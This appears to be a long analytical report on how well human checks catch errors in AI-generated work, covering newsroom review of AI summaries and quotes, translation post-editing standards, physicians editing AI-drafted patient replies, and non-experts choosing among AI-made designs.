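VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The one-in-six rejection rate doesn't show how many faulty suggestions still reach the journalist.

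At Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. AI isn't allowed to write these stories, but it writes a short version of each finished one, which the reporter checks first and then an editor. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter who knows the story needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes for the check, and that the editor adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes, so on these estimates the reporter saves at least a minute per story. That saving holds if the editor would read a handwritten summary anyway. If the editor's check is an extra step, the two checks together could take up to four minutes, and the saving might disappear on some stories.

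The development editor also guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or because it misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. He says invented content "almost never" occurs, and there is no known case of the paper publishing a critical mistake this way. These are estimates from his general view of the work, and the one in ten can include only faults that somebody noticed. If reporters and editors together notice 80 percent of faulty summaries, then 12.5 percent are faulty when they arrive and 2.5 percent are still faulty when published. At 15 to 20 summaries a day, that would mean publishing a faulty one every two or three days, though most would presumably be clumsy or poorly focused rather than false.

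### Is checking cheap for the person who did the work?

Trattner concludes that the time a check takes depends heavily on who does it, and that the check at Bergens Tidende is quick because the reporter already knows what a right answer looks like. In an office, he argues, the checker has often not done the work and must first find out what the answer should be. In a survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, the software company Workday found that rework took up nearly 40 percent of the time that AI saved. In another survey, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 US employees reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't.

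This explanation fits the fact-checking procedure. A reporter who has just finished a story knows where each claim came from and can compare it with its source almost immediately. In Lijo's search model, this makes the average time to find a fault much shorter, which lowers both the optimal checking time and the released error rate.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The office surveys relied on respondents' estimates of their own time, and Bergens Tidende differs from those offices in having shorter texts and a narrower task, as well as different checkers. Trattner points out that he cannot separate two of these causes, because a narrow task may produce fewer errors and a knowledgeable checker may spot the remaining ones faster. A colleague at Schibsted's AI unit told him that hallucinations (invented content) were "surprisingly common" in AI-generated material in general. An experiment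 could settle the matter by giving the same AI summaries, with planted errors, to the reporters who wrote the stories and to colleagues who did not, then comparing how long each group took and what share of the errors it caught.

Fjell-Ljom's experience shows that summarising is not always a safe task for AI. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), editor-in-chief Liv Maren Mæhre Vold and her colleague Iver Waldahl Lillegjære describe the newspaper's use of AI on more than a hundred cases since January (Vold, 2026). When they asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, it several times returned quotations, although the minutes contained none. The content of the quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Models also mixed up dates and sums and stated conclusions more confidently than the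 sources justified.

An invented quote with accurate content is hard to catch for a checker who relies on her knowledge of the subject, because everything in it fits what she knows. She has to remember that the minutes contain no quotations, or open them again. Fjell-Ljom reduced the problem by having the model check the quotes in its own answer. The comparison with Bergens Tidende is loose, because Fjell-Ljom runs its models on its own machine, acknowledges that such models are not always as strong, and has not yet built repeatable, systematic tests.

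A case from the books pages of *The New York Times* counts more directly against the claim. Alex Preston, a freelance reviewer, used an AI tool on his own draft of a review. The tool inserted language from a review of the same book in *The Guardian*, and Tobitt reports that Preston failed to identify and remove it. A reader noticed the resemblance. Preston had written the original draft and knew the book, but he couldn't have learned from either where the new sentences came from. He needed to compare the tool's version with his own draft, which would have exposed the additions, or with other published reviews. It is unclear from his statement how closely he read the result. The closest description of what he did is a check without the relevant source in front of him.

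The claim is therefore plausible when the AI system only shortens or rearranges what the checker wrote, and less plausible when the system can add new material. The author of a story will also not notice an error of her own that the summary repeats. If she misheard a budget figure at a council meeting, she will recognise the same figure in the summary and approve it.

It also matters whether the person who did the work does the check. At *The Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, some reporters file notes from which an AI tool drafts articles. Its editor, Chris Quinn, claims that this frees an extra workday for each reporter every week, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. That would fit Trattner's view that checking can take less work than writing, but Quinn's claim is a defence of his own policy and includes no error rate. The articles carry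 a note that staff reviewed them, but it doesn't specify whether the reporter who took the notes did. In September 2026 the paper's website put the byline of another reporter, Kaitlin Durbin, on a story that she had neither written nor reviewed. She was on her honeymoon. The site later replaced her name with that of its AI-assisted desk and described the byline as an error.

### Errors that reached publication

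Published failures can show which part of a check broke down, but not how often checks fail. Press Gazette's tracker lists only cases that came to light and doesn't count the AI-assisted articles that editors checked successfully.

Some organisations have acknowledged that nobody did the check. In spring 2026 *The New York Times* published a remark about "turncoats" who should resign their seats, attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. The remark was actually an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The paper corrected the article more than two weeks later, with a note stating that the reporter should have checked the tool's output for accuracy. In 2025 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* published an AI-generated fact box with errors about an author's books and prizes. Its procedures always required human control and approval, but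 its editor-in-chief admitted that nobody had fact-checked this one. In both cases a rule required a check, and a reader who relied on the rule would have wrongly concluded that the article had been checked.

The technology site *Ars Technica* had a similar failure even though the source was easily available. A reporter wanted verbatim passages from a blog post by the software engineer Scott Shambaugh but got AI paraphrases, which he mistook for quotations. He acknowledged that he had not compared them with the post before putting them in his draft. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that the article carried two bylines, but a second author adds protection only by checking the first author's quotes. *Ars Technica* has since barred reporters from using AI tools to extract or summarise material that they attribute to a named source.

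*Science* magazine published an article by someone who was impersonating the British journalist Caroline Williams and had apparently used AI to write it. The editors had communicated with the impostor only by email and lacked evidence about the text's origin. The real Williams, who later saw the original draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and said that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. *Science* removed the article three months later. It had found no specific factual errors, but two of the quotes had appeared in earlier stories by other writers. Editing for style may have made the deception harder to spot by removing the clumsiness that could have warned a later reader.

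CNET is the clearest case of editors reviewing AI drafts and missing errors. In late 2022 the technology site began publishing personal finance explainers that an AI had drafted and its editors had expanded and edited. After one article drew criticism for factual errors, the team audited all 77 and issued corrections on 41, or 53 percent. According to the editor-inchief, only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. The drafts came from an early system, so the figure is not an estimate of how often current models make errors. But the same team found the errors in the audit, which suggests that its first edit had not checked every figure against a source.

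The failure of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* (2026), a book about AI's effects on truth, is harder to classify. The Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint from *The New York Times*, describes more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotes in the sections the *Times* examined. Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors and pointed out that he had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in the book. The article doesn't establish whether anyone compared the quotes with their sources before publication, so the check may have failed or never taken place.

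The quotes show how much work such a comparison takes. Rosenbaum attributed two to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who replied that they were not in it. A checker would have had to search the whole book to discover that. Another quote was authentic, but Meredith Broussard had said it in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. A checker with only the cited book would have wrongly concluded that the quote was fake. A quote from the philosopher Lee McIntyre joined real words to invented ones. McIntyre found the ideas in his disputed quotes "concordant with my work", so even an expert on McIntyre who read the passage for plausibility might have approved it.

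Copy-checking also fails in print. In July 2026 *Marie Claire Australia* published a paragraph explaining why one phrase sounded more "magazine-style" than another, left over from a reporter's exchange with an AI tool. In May, an article in *The Telegraph* included what appeared to be a chatbot's offer of two more subheadings. An attentive reader would have seen these faults without checking a source. Either nobody read the final version closely or the text was added after the last reading. *The Telegraph* declined to comment.

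### What each check guarantees

A competent copy-check of the final version is evidence that the text uses correct language, follows the house style and has no contradictions that the checker noticed. It provides almost no evidence about whether the claims are true.

Suppose, for illustration, that an article makes 20 factual claims and that the AI system gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Without any check, about 64 percent of such articles (1 − 0.95^20) contain at least one false claim. If a copy-checker corrects 10 percent of the false claims, because they conflict with something else on the page, about 60 percent of the articles still contain at least one. If a fact-checker corrects 95 percent of the false claims, about 5 percent of the articles still contain at least one.

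The editor's result depends on her listing every claim. If she overlooks five of the 20 claims and checks the other 15 as well as before, about 25 percent of the articles still contain a false claim. Most of the remaining errors are among the claims she never looked up.

A fact-check supports the statement that each listed claim agreed with a named source on the day of the check. The claim is true only if the source is also right. The check doesn't cover facts missing from the draft, unless the checker also went through the sources to see what the draft left out. It also doesn't cover whether the wording was copied from someone else's work, and it applies only to the version that was checked.

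## Editing by experts: translators and clinicians

Translators and physicians who edit machine-made drafts usually know the subject better than a general editor, and they often have a source text or a patient's record to check the draft against. This section starts with definitions from translation, which has had an international standard for post-editing since 2017.

### Light and full post-editing

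The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) wrote ISO 18587 for translation companies, their clients and post-editors. The standard distinguishes light post-editing, which aims at a text that is "merely comprehensible", from full post-editing, which aims at a product comparable to a human translation. The choice depends on the text's purpose and the client's requirements. A hotel manager who wants to know whether a guest's review in Korean is a complaint needs only a light post-edit, but the hotel's fire instructions need a full one.

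The standard sets requirements only for full post-editing, and an annex describes light post-editing for information. A post-editor works with the source, the machine's output and the final version, checking accuracy and comprehensibility, improving readability and correcting errors. Accuracy here means agreement with the source, so full post-editing includes checking facts against the source text.

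ISO defines two further, separate checks, called revision and verification. In revision, a bilingual reviser compares the translation with the source to see whether it suits the agreed purpose. In verification, the project manager confirms that the work meets the specifications after the post-editor has finished. A project manager who can't read Korean could still confirm that a file is complete and in the right format. Verification alone therefore doesn't mean that a second person compared the translation with the source, and a client who wants that comparison should ask specifically for a revision.

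ISO lists a draft second edition of the standard, which will replace the current one and covers "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation output. DIN (2026), the German standards body, is holding a public enquiry on the draft until 11 November 2026. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for a British trade association of translation companies, explains that the working group wanted the new term so that the standard would include generative AI and large language models. The revision keeps the two levels but ties the choice between them more closely to the customer's specifications and to an assessment of risk. It also adds a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing.

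### The post-editor who cannot read the source

Some organisations might ask a monolingual post-editor, who knows only the target language, to tidy up a machine translation. This editor can change any of the text but cannot compare it with the source. Suppose a German maintenance manual tells technicians to close a valve before opening a lid, and the machine's English version reads "Close the valve after opening the lid." The English is grammatical and clear, so an editor who reads no German could reword the sentence and leave the mistake in place.

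*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a comparison of groups of post-editors in specialised translation, separates errors of content transfer, such as omissions, additions and distortions, from errors of language, such as faulty agreement, spelling and punctuation. A monolingual post-editor, who works without reading the source, can correct most language errors but may miss an omission, because the sentences on either side of the gap can still fit together. The two categories don't exactly match what a monolingual post-editor can and cannot find, though. Anyone can see a German word left in an English sentence, although the paper classes it as a transfer error. A translation that is more formal than the original contains a language error under this scheme, but only someone who reads the source can detect it.

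In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), researchers reviewed 333 errors that evaluators had reported in machine translations. They judged that a reader could detect 325 of them (98 percent) from the translation alone, including 143 of the 149 major errors. This is evidence against dismissing monolingual editing, since a mistranslation often produces a sentence that makes no sense in context.

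The 98 percent is probably higher than the share of errors a monolingual post-editor would catch at work. The researchers classified errors that somebody had already found, and it is easier to see that a sentence is odd once you know it is wrong. The count also leaves out any mistranslation that no evaluator reported. Six of the eight errors that a reader could not detect were major, so the few errors left after a perfect monolingual edit may be mostly serious. A more fluent translation system might make errors harder to notice.

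Noticing an error is also easier than repairing it. If the draft reads "Change the filter not after 500 hours", a post-editor working without the source will see that something is wrong. She might write "Do not change the filter after 500 hours" or "Change the filter within 500 hours", which mean nearly opposite things, and she can't tell which is right without the source. If she guesses wrong, a bilingual colleague who would have stopped at the garbled sentence may read past the mistake. She would do better to leave the sentence alone and flag it. Technical knowledge can partly make up for the missing source, since an engineer might know that a valve has to be closed first, but it won't help with a part number or a date.

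A bilingual post-editor can avoid these traps but still starts from the machine's sentence. *Post-editese* (2019) describes post-edited language as "an exacerbated translationese". Linguists use "translationese" for the features that distinguish translations from texts originally written in a language, such as sentence patterns that follow the source. If post-editing makes those features stronger, a post-edited text differs from an ordinary human translation even when it is accurate. Making it "comparable to a human translation" would then take more than correcting errors.

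### Physicians who edit AI-drafted replies

Many health systems let patients message their physicians through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. Physicians have medical training, the patient's message and usually the patient's record, so they should rarely face the monolingual post-editor's difficulty. Joshua Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test how well physicians catch errors in these drafts.

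According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area and asked them to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to invented patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
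- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 65 percent of the physicians missed the error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent the draft without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary for clinicians, reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts. At that rate, a physician sends between two and three faulty replies out of 18.

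At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent the faulty draft unedited. So at least four physicians changed the wording of each faulty draft but left the error in.

Lack of evidence explains little of this. The child's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and every participant could read it, yet only five of the 20 flagged the problem. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, much of which might have been correct for a child who had one. To find the fault, a physician had to infer from the message what the child might have and notice that the draft didn't mention it. The heater advertisement had a similar omission in its missing warning, though here a child's life could depend on it. The vaccination guidance differs because a physician who hadn't kept up with the recommendations would have needed to look them up.

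The physicians' own impressions did not reflect these results. Of the 20 physicians, 90 percent said they trusted the AI system's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest several possible explanations, including automation bias, workload and a loss of vigilance when most drafts are sound.

The study is small, and physicians might take more care with real patients they know. All the participants worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis while writing their own replies. The average covers only four errors, and a different four could have raised or lowered it. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a catch rate near 100 percent, which a patient might assume on learning that a physician had reviewed the message.

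### Dictated notes, where review removed most serious errors

An older study of medical dictation found human review to be far more effective. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two US health care organisations in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed the note. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared all three versions with it.

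| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

Zhou and colleagues counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or litigation. The transcriptionists' edits cut these errors by about 91 percent, and the physicians' review cut the remainder by about half. The researchers followed the same notes from stage to stage, so differences between easy and hard notes cannot explain the improvement.

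The transcriptionists had two advantages over the physicians in Biro's simulation. They could check the text against a recording of the physician, and they knew that almost every draft would need work. Their software made about 38 errors per note, many of them absurd, such as "cereal" for "serial", so they could not have concluded that it was usually right. In the simulation, by contrast, 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the significant errors.

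Even so, some important errors passed both reviewers. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and the words were still missing when the physician signed the note. The shorter instruction reads normally, so only the recording or the physician's memory could have exposed the omission. Other faults were visible in the note itself. Transcriptionists mark a word they can't make out with a row of question marks for the physician to replace, and 16 of the signed notes still contained such marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some physicians may not review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

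The true number of errors was probably somewhat higher than the table shows. In a sample of 33 notes, the two annotators each missed about 22 percent of the errors the other marked, although most of the differences involved minor changes to ordinary English words.

The speech recognition in the study is a decade old, and its error rates no longer describe what clinicians receive. Newer systems, known as ambient scribes, draft the note from the conversation during a visit. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested five of them on simulated visits. Omissions made up between 74 and 80 percent of the errors in each platform's draft notes. A transcriptionist can catch a missing word by listening to the recording, but a physician who reads a fluent summary at the end of the day has to remember that the patient mentioned a fall. A colleague who was not at the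 visit would have no memory of it to check the note against.

### AI-drafted replies in daily use

Clinicians in ordinary practice use AI-drafted replies less readily than the simulation might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, which nearly always needed editing before sending. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Measurements of time saved were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work.

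The Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* tracked 919 messages sent to patients by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties over 16 weeks. The clinicians started 529 messages from the AI draft and 390 from a blank reply. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in 227 of the 529, so only about a quarter of all the messages contained more than a tenth of an AI draft.

In one case from the study, the draft said that norovirus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested waiting until then to send a sample. The clinician changed the medical advice as well as the tone, expressing sympathy, naming the particular test and advising a wait until four weeks after the virus.

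A study of US primary care, included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found a similar pattern. It examined 10,679 replies, comparing physicians who had access to drafts with physicians who did not. Access increased reading time and the length of replies but did not change the time spent replying. In examples, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries while editing its substance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* includes one such example, in which a 103-word draft became a 59-word reply.

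These findings are more consistent with the simulation than they first appear. Clinicians who ignore a draft avoid its errors, though they can still make their own. The simulation concerns what happens when clinicians work from a faulty draft, and the studies of daily use don't establish how often an error then survives. The longer reading times are also ambiguous, because physicians may have been checking the drafts or may just have had more text to read.

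### Estimating edits from 146,000 conversations

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the work of editing on a much larger scale. The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, collected 146,000 exchanges in which a patient wrote through a hospital's portal and a clinician answered. They trained models on 144,000 of these and built their test sets from the rest. Models drafted replies to the test messages, and another model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. The researchers inferred from the differences how much editing each draft would need, without having anyone edit the drafts.

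The comparison sorts content into three groups. M is the amount of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, D the amount that the clinician would have to delete, and A the amount that the clinician would have to add. The score is

2M / (2M + D + A)

Suppose the draft has eight sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two of them match. Then two sentences are kept (M = 2), six are deleted (D = 6) and two are added (A = 2), and the score is 4/12, or 33 percent. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, assuming deleting counts as much as adding.

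The best models scored 25 to 26 percent. The formula compares the edits with the effort of deleting the entire draft and then writing the entire reply, but a clinician who ignores the draft doesn't have to delete anything, so the score doesn't mean that she saves a quarter of the work. In the example, she could write four sentences from scratch, or keep two from the draft, delete six and write two. Whether using the draft saves any time depends on how quickly she can find the two sentences worth keeping.

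The study did not measure how long anyone took to edit or write replies, yet Dartmouth's account of it, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing replies than they would need to write them. The same account lists actual editing time as a subject for future work. It also describes the portal as one that uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital network prohibits the use of the researchers' models for live patient messages.

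The researchers collected three expert clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and scored each reply as if it were a draft for another expert. The average was 24 percent, slightly below the best AI systems. By this measure, a competent colleague's reply needs about as much editing as a good AI draft. Much of the predicted editing must therefore reflect differences in judgement and style, so it is not a count of errors.

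The study also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while small models without special adaptation did so in 2 percent of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, compared with 34 percent of replies for clinicians. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

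### Why the amount of editing does not measure checking

Researchers often measure the work of editing by how far the final text differs from the draft. A common measure in translation is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions + shifts) / words in the edited text

A shift moves a word or phrase to another position. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing in several languages, used this rate to compare two translation systems. The rate varied widely between systems and languages, and editing effort correlated poorly with automatic scores of translation quality. The study also labeled sentences that the translators left unedited as "error-less". That is a reasonable shorthand when a professional has compared each sentence with its source. It would be unsafe for a busy physician's inbox, where the physician may leave a message unedited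 because she found nothing wrong or because she didn't check it.

An invented example shows the difference between the two activities. A patient's record specifies a dose of 20 mg, but the AI draft reads "Take 40 mg every morning and call if dizziness worsens." A draft for a second patient on the same dose is identical except that it correctly gives 20 mg.

| What the physician does | Message sent | Edit rate | Dose |
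|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the faulty draft without opening the record | "Please have 40 mg at breakfast; phone us about any dizziness." | 82% | Wrong |
| Checks the faulty draft against the record and corrects the figure | "Take 20 mg every morning and call if dizziness worsens." | 10% | Right |
| Checks the sound draft against the record and sends it | "Take 20 mg every morning and call if dizziness worsens." | 0% | Right |
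| Sends the sound draft unread | "Take 20 mg every morning and call if dizziness worsens." | 0% | Right |

The physician who never opened the record has by far the highest edit rate and produces the only dangerous message. Changing one number gives an edit rate of 10 percent but removes the entire risk of a double dose. Nobody could tell from a log of edits which physician verified the sound draft and which one didn't read it.

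For each faulty draft in Biro's simulation, at least four physicians edited the text without removing the error. Rewording a sentence draws attention to how it sounds, which doesn't show whether a dose is correct. Physicians may also feel that they have reviewed a message because they worked on it.

Measures of time have a similar weakness if they cover the wrong interval. In the dictation study, physicians signed notes a median of about 23 hours after the notes were returned to them, and the longest delay was 146 days. The notes must have been waiting for almost all of that time. A log of which documents the physician opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, although a person can have a document open without comparing it with anything.

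Edit rates can still support a conclusion if an organisation knows from another source how often its drafts are wrong. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error and a physician has sent 500 typical drafts unchanged, about 25 faulty messages have gone out, however carefully she read them. This estimate doesn't hold if she discards faulty drafts and writes her own replies, because the drafts she sends unchanged could then all be correct. The organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors by deliberately planting some, called seeded errors, and counting how many get through review.

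### When an expert's edit supports a guarantee

A bilingual post-editor who has compared every sentence with the source can say that the translation agrees with it, as far as a competent translator could tell. ISO 18587 sets human translation as the benchmark for full post-editing, but human translators also make mistakes, so meeting the standard doesn't imply a particular error rate. Crossley notes that companies can get certified to show clients that they follow a regulated process. Certification is evidence of how a company works and whom it employs, but it can't establish that the German manual's valve instruction was translated correctly. A post-editor who couldn't read German can say only that the English is fluent and makes sense to its reader.

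Any guarantee based on a clinician's edit has to distinguish errors of medical knowledge from errors about the patient. A physician can use her training to catch advice that would be wrong for anybody, but she can confirm a dose, an allergy or a test result only by checking the record. Most physicians in the simulation missed the child's ketoacidosis even when the evidence was on the screen, so a physician's qualifications and her power to rewrite the message aren't enough to justify calling it safe. There was a stronger case for trusting dictated notes from 2016, because a transcriptionist and the author had both worked on them, but about one in 13 signed notes still contained a clinically significant error.

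Patients usually see none of these distinctions. The 103-word draft in the US study ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, even before the physician had made any changes. If the physician instead added a note after checking the dose and test results against the patient's record, it would claim less about the message as a whole, but the patient could rely on it for those two things.

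## Accepting or rejecting without editing: designs judged by non-experts

A person who can only accept or reject selects from what the AI system offers and adds nothing to it. If each candidate has a probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others, the probability that n candidates include at least one acceptable design is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 30 percent, four candidates have a 76 percent chance of including an acceptable design, and ten have a 97 percent chance. A shop owner who can't draw can therefore get a print he likes by looking at several, even if he dislikes seven in ten of the prints the system makes.

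Candidates are often not independent, though, because they all come from the same instructions. Suppose the system misunderstands the instructions half the time and then offers nothing acceptable, but when it understands them, each design has a 60 percent chance of being acceptable. Each design's overall chance is still 30 percent, but a set of four now includes an acceptable one only 49 percent of the time, and adding more candidates cannot raise that above 50 percent. The owner would do better to reword his request than to ask for more designs.

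Choosing also doesn't reduce the rate of a defect that is unrelated to what the person looks at. If 20 percent of all prints have such a defect, so do 20 percent of the prints the owner chooses, whether he picks from four or four hundred. In 100 batches of four, he finds a design he likes in 76, and about 15 of the 76 designs he picks are defective. A reviewer who could also see the defect would find a design that is both likeable and sound in about 67 batches and release no defective ones. The owner gets nearly as many sound designs, about 61, but he can't tell them apart from the 15 defective ones.

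### A logo and a shelf bracket

Suppose the owner of the T-shirt shop asks an AI system for a logo and a 3D-printed bracket to hold up a shelf. He can judge some of the properties that matter by looking, but not others.

| Question | Can the owner judge by looking? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does he like the logo? | Yes | His own opinion |
| Does it suit the shop? | Mostly | His knowledge of his customers |
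| Does it resemble a registered trademark? | Only if he knows the mark | A search of the register and a legal opinion |
| Can colour-blind customers read it? | Not if he has normal colour vision | A contrast measurement, or colour-blind readers |
| Will its finest lines print? | Rarely | A test print at the final size |
| Does the bracket match the shelf? | Yes | His own opinion |
| Will the bracket hold the load? | No | A calculation and a load test |

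Red lettering on a green background of about the same lightness can look clear to the owner but be almost unreadable to a customer with red-green colour blindness. A line 1 mm thick on a logo 20 cm wide shrinks to 0.1 mm on a 2 cm neck label and may not print. The owner would recognise a famous sports brand's mark but not one that a small clothing firm registered last year. Whether he holds any copyright in a logo he merely chose is a separate legal question.

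The bracket's strength depends on dimensions that hardly affect how it looks. For a simple horizontal arm fixed to the wall, the greatest bending stress is

6FL / (bh²)

where F is the load, L its distance from the wall, b the width of the arm and h its height. Suppose the bracket carries 80 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg of shirts, at 125 mm from the wall, and the arm is 20 mm wide and 10 mm high. The stress is then 30 newtons per square millimetre. If the arm is only 7 mm high, the stress rises to 61, because the height enters the formula squared. A plastic that breaks at 50 would hold in the first case and fail in the second. In a picture of the two brackets, the owner would see a difference of 3 mm and might find the slimmer one more elegant.

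If the owner prefers slim brackets, and slim ones break more often, his choice raises the failure rate. Suppose half of the brackets are slim and half are sturdy, and that 30 percent of the slim ones and 10 percent of the sturdy ones would break, or 20 percent overall. If the owner picks a slim one four times out of five, 26 percent of the brackets he accepts would break. Someone who distrusts thin brackets would accept fewer bad ones than average without doing any calculation. A hidden defect is therefore as common among the chosen designs as among all the designs only when it is unrelated to how they look.

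Professionals can't judge every hidden property at a glance either. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), five professional designers scored 40 product concepts on novelty, feasibility, usability, range of functions and lifetime cost. The assessment took about half an hour, or 45 seconds per concept. Such scores are useful for comparing rough ideas, but a high feasibility score doesn't mean that anyone has tested the design.

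### When the user's taste is the standard

Some designs only need to please the person choosing them. If someone picks a print for their own living room, an expert who calls it ugly hasn't found an error. *UI-Bench* (2025), which compares AI tools that build apps and websites, notes that aesthetic quality has no single objective ground truth and that earlier research found only moderate agreement between raters.

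Trained designers disagree with one another a great deal. In *DesignPref* (2025), designers stated which of two interface screens they preferred, and any two designers agreed 62.4 percent of the time on average. Since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, researchers correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.25. If the T-shirt shop's owner hired a designer to choose between pairs of screens, a second designer would disagree with nearly four in ten of the choices. Agreement was highest for screens with forms, at 72 percent, and close to chance for login flows and media players.

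Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because designers agree closely when a question has a checkable answer. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two professional designers labelled whether pairs of images showed the same subject. They agreed on 96.1 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa was 0.89 for whether sets of designs were consistent.

Designers agreed only weakly when they compared the usability of AI-made websites for *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), although usability might seem closer to a matter of fact than beauty is. Their agreement was 0.308 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure with the same end points as kappa. The researchers had expected a fair amount of disagreement because each comparison involved sites that the same model had made from the same prompt. Designers might agree more about sites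 that differ more.

These results support letting users choose when the design only has to suit their own taste. None of them compares designers with laypeople at predicting whether a shopper will find the checkout button, so they don't show that design training is useless. The owner's taste is a weaker standard for the logo than for the living-room print, because the logo has to appeal to his customers.

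Some design methods separate a part's look, which a person judges, from its ability to carry a load, which software calculates. In topology optimisation, the software calculates where the part needs material to carry that load. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that steer this process toward shapes a person prefers. An AI judge can't fully replace the person, however. Its scores followed the human reviewers' average ratings well, but exactly matched an individual reviewer's score only 30 to 32 percent of the time for one set of designs and 10 to 25 percent for another.

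### What non-experts notice

People who make designs with an AI system may be right about which of two tools is better but exaggerate the difference. *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) compared designs that participants made with a new AI design tool and with a baseline. Participants rated their own designs 3.99 on average with the new tool and 3.11 with the baseline. Expert raters also preferred the designs made with the new tool, but by 4.05 to 3.78, a gap less than a third as large. Since participants were judging their own work, pride or enthusiasm for the new tool may have widened the gap in their ratings.

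*Beyond Correctness*, an October 2026 study of first-year software engineering students, shows what leads novices to intervene when they are free to edit. The 145 students recorded 962 exchanges with AI systems, rated 82 percent of the outputs perfect, and described 172 interventions. In 74.4 percent of the interventions, the output didn't fit the task, for example because it was too generic or ignored the project's limits. In 16.9 percent, the student saw an error of fact, logic or format. Some interventions involved both problems, and in 15.1 percent the researchers could identify neither.

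The pattern may have arisen because novices find fitness easier to judge than correctness, or because the outputs contained few errors. The course probably also encouraged it by emphasising requirements and design over programming. The researchers coded what the students perceived and did not establish how many outputs were wrong, so the figures don't show what share of errors the students caught. Students also had to describe an intervention only when they had rated an output as flawed, and they may have left some interventions out.

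The study gives clearer evidence of how limiting these students to accepting or rejecting outputs would have affected them. Of the 149 interventions in which the researchers could tell what the student did, only 11 (7.4 percent) were outright rejections. In about half, the student changed the output directly, and in most of the rest the student refined the prompt or asked for clarification. With only those two options, students in the other 138 cases would have had to accept an output they wanted to change or go without it.

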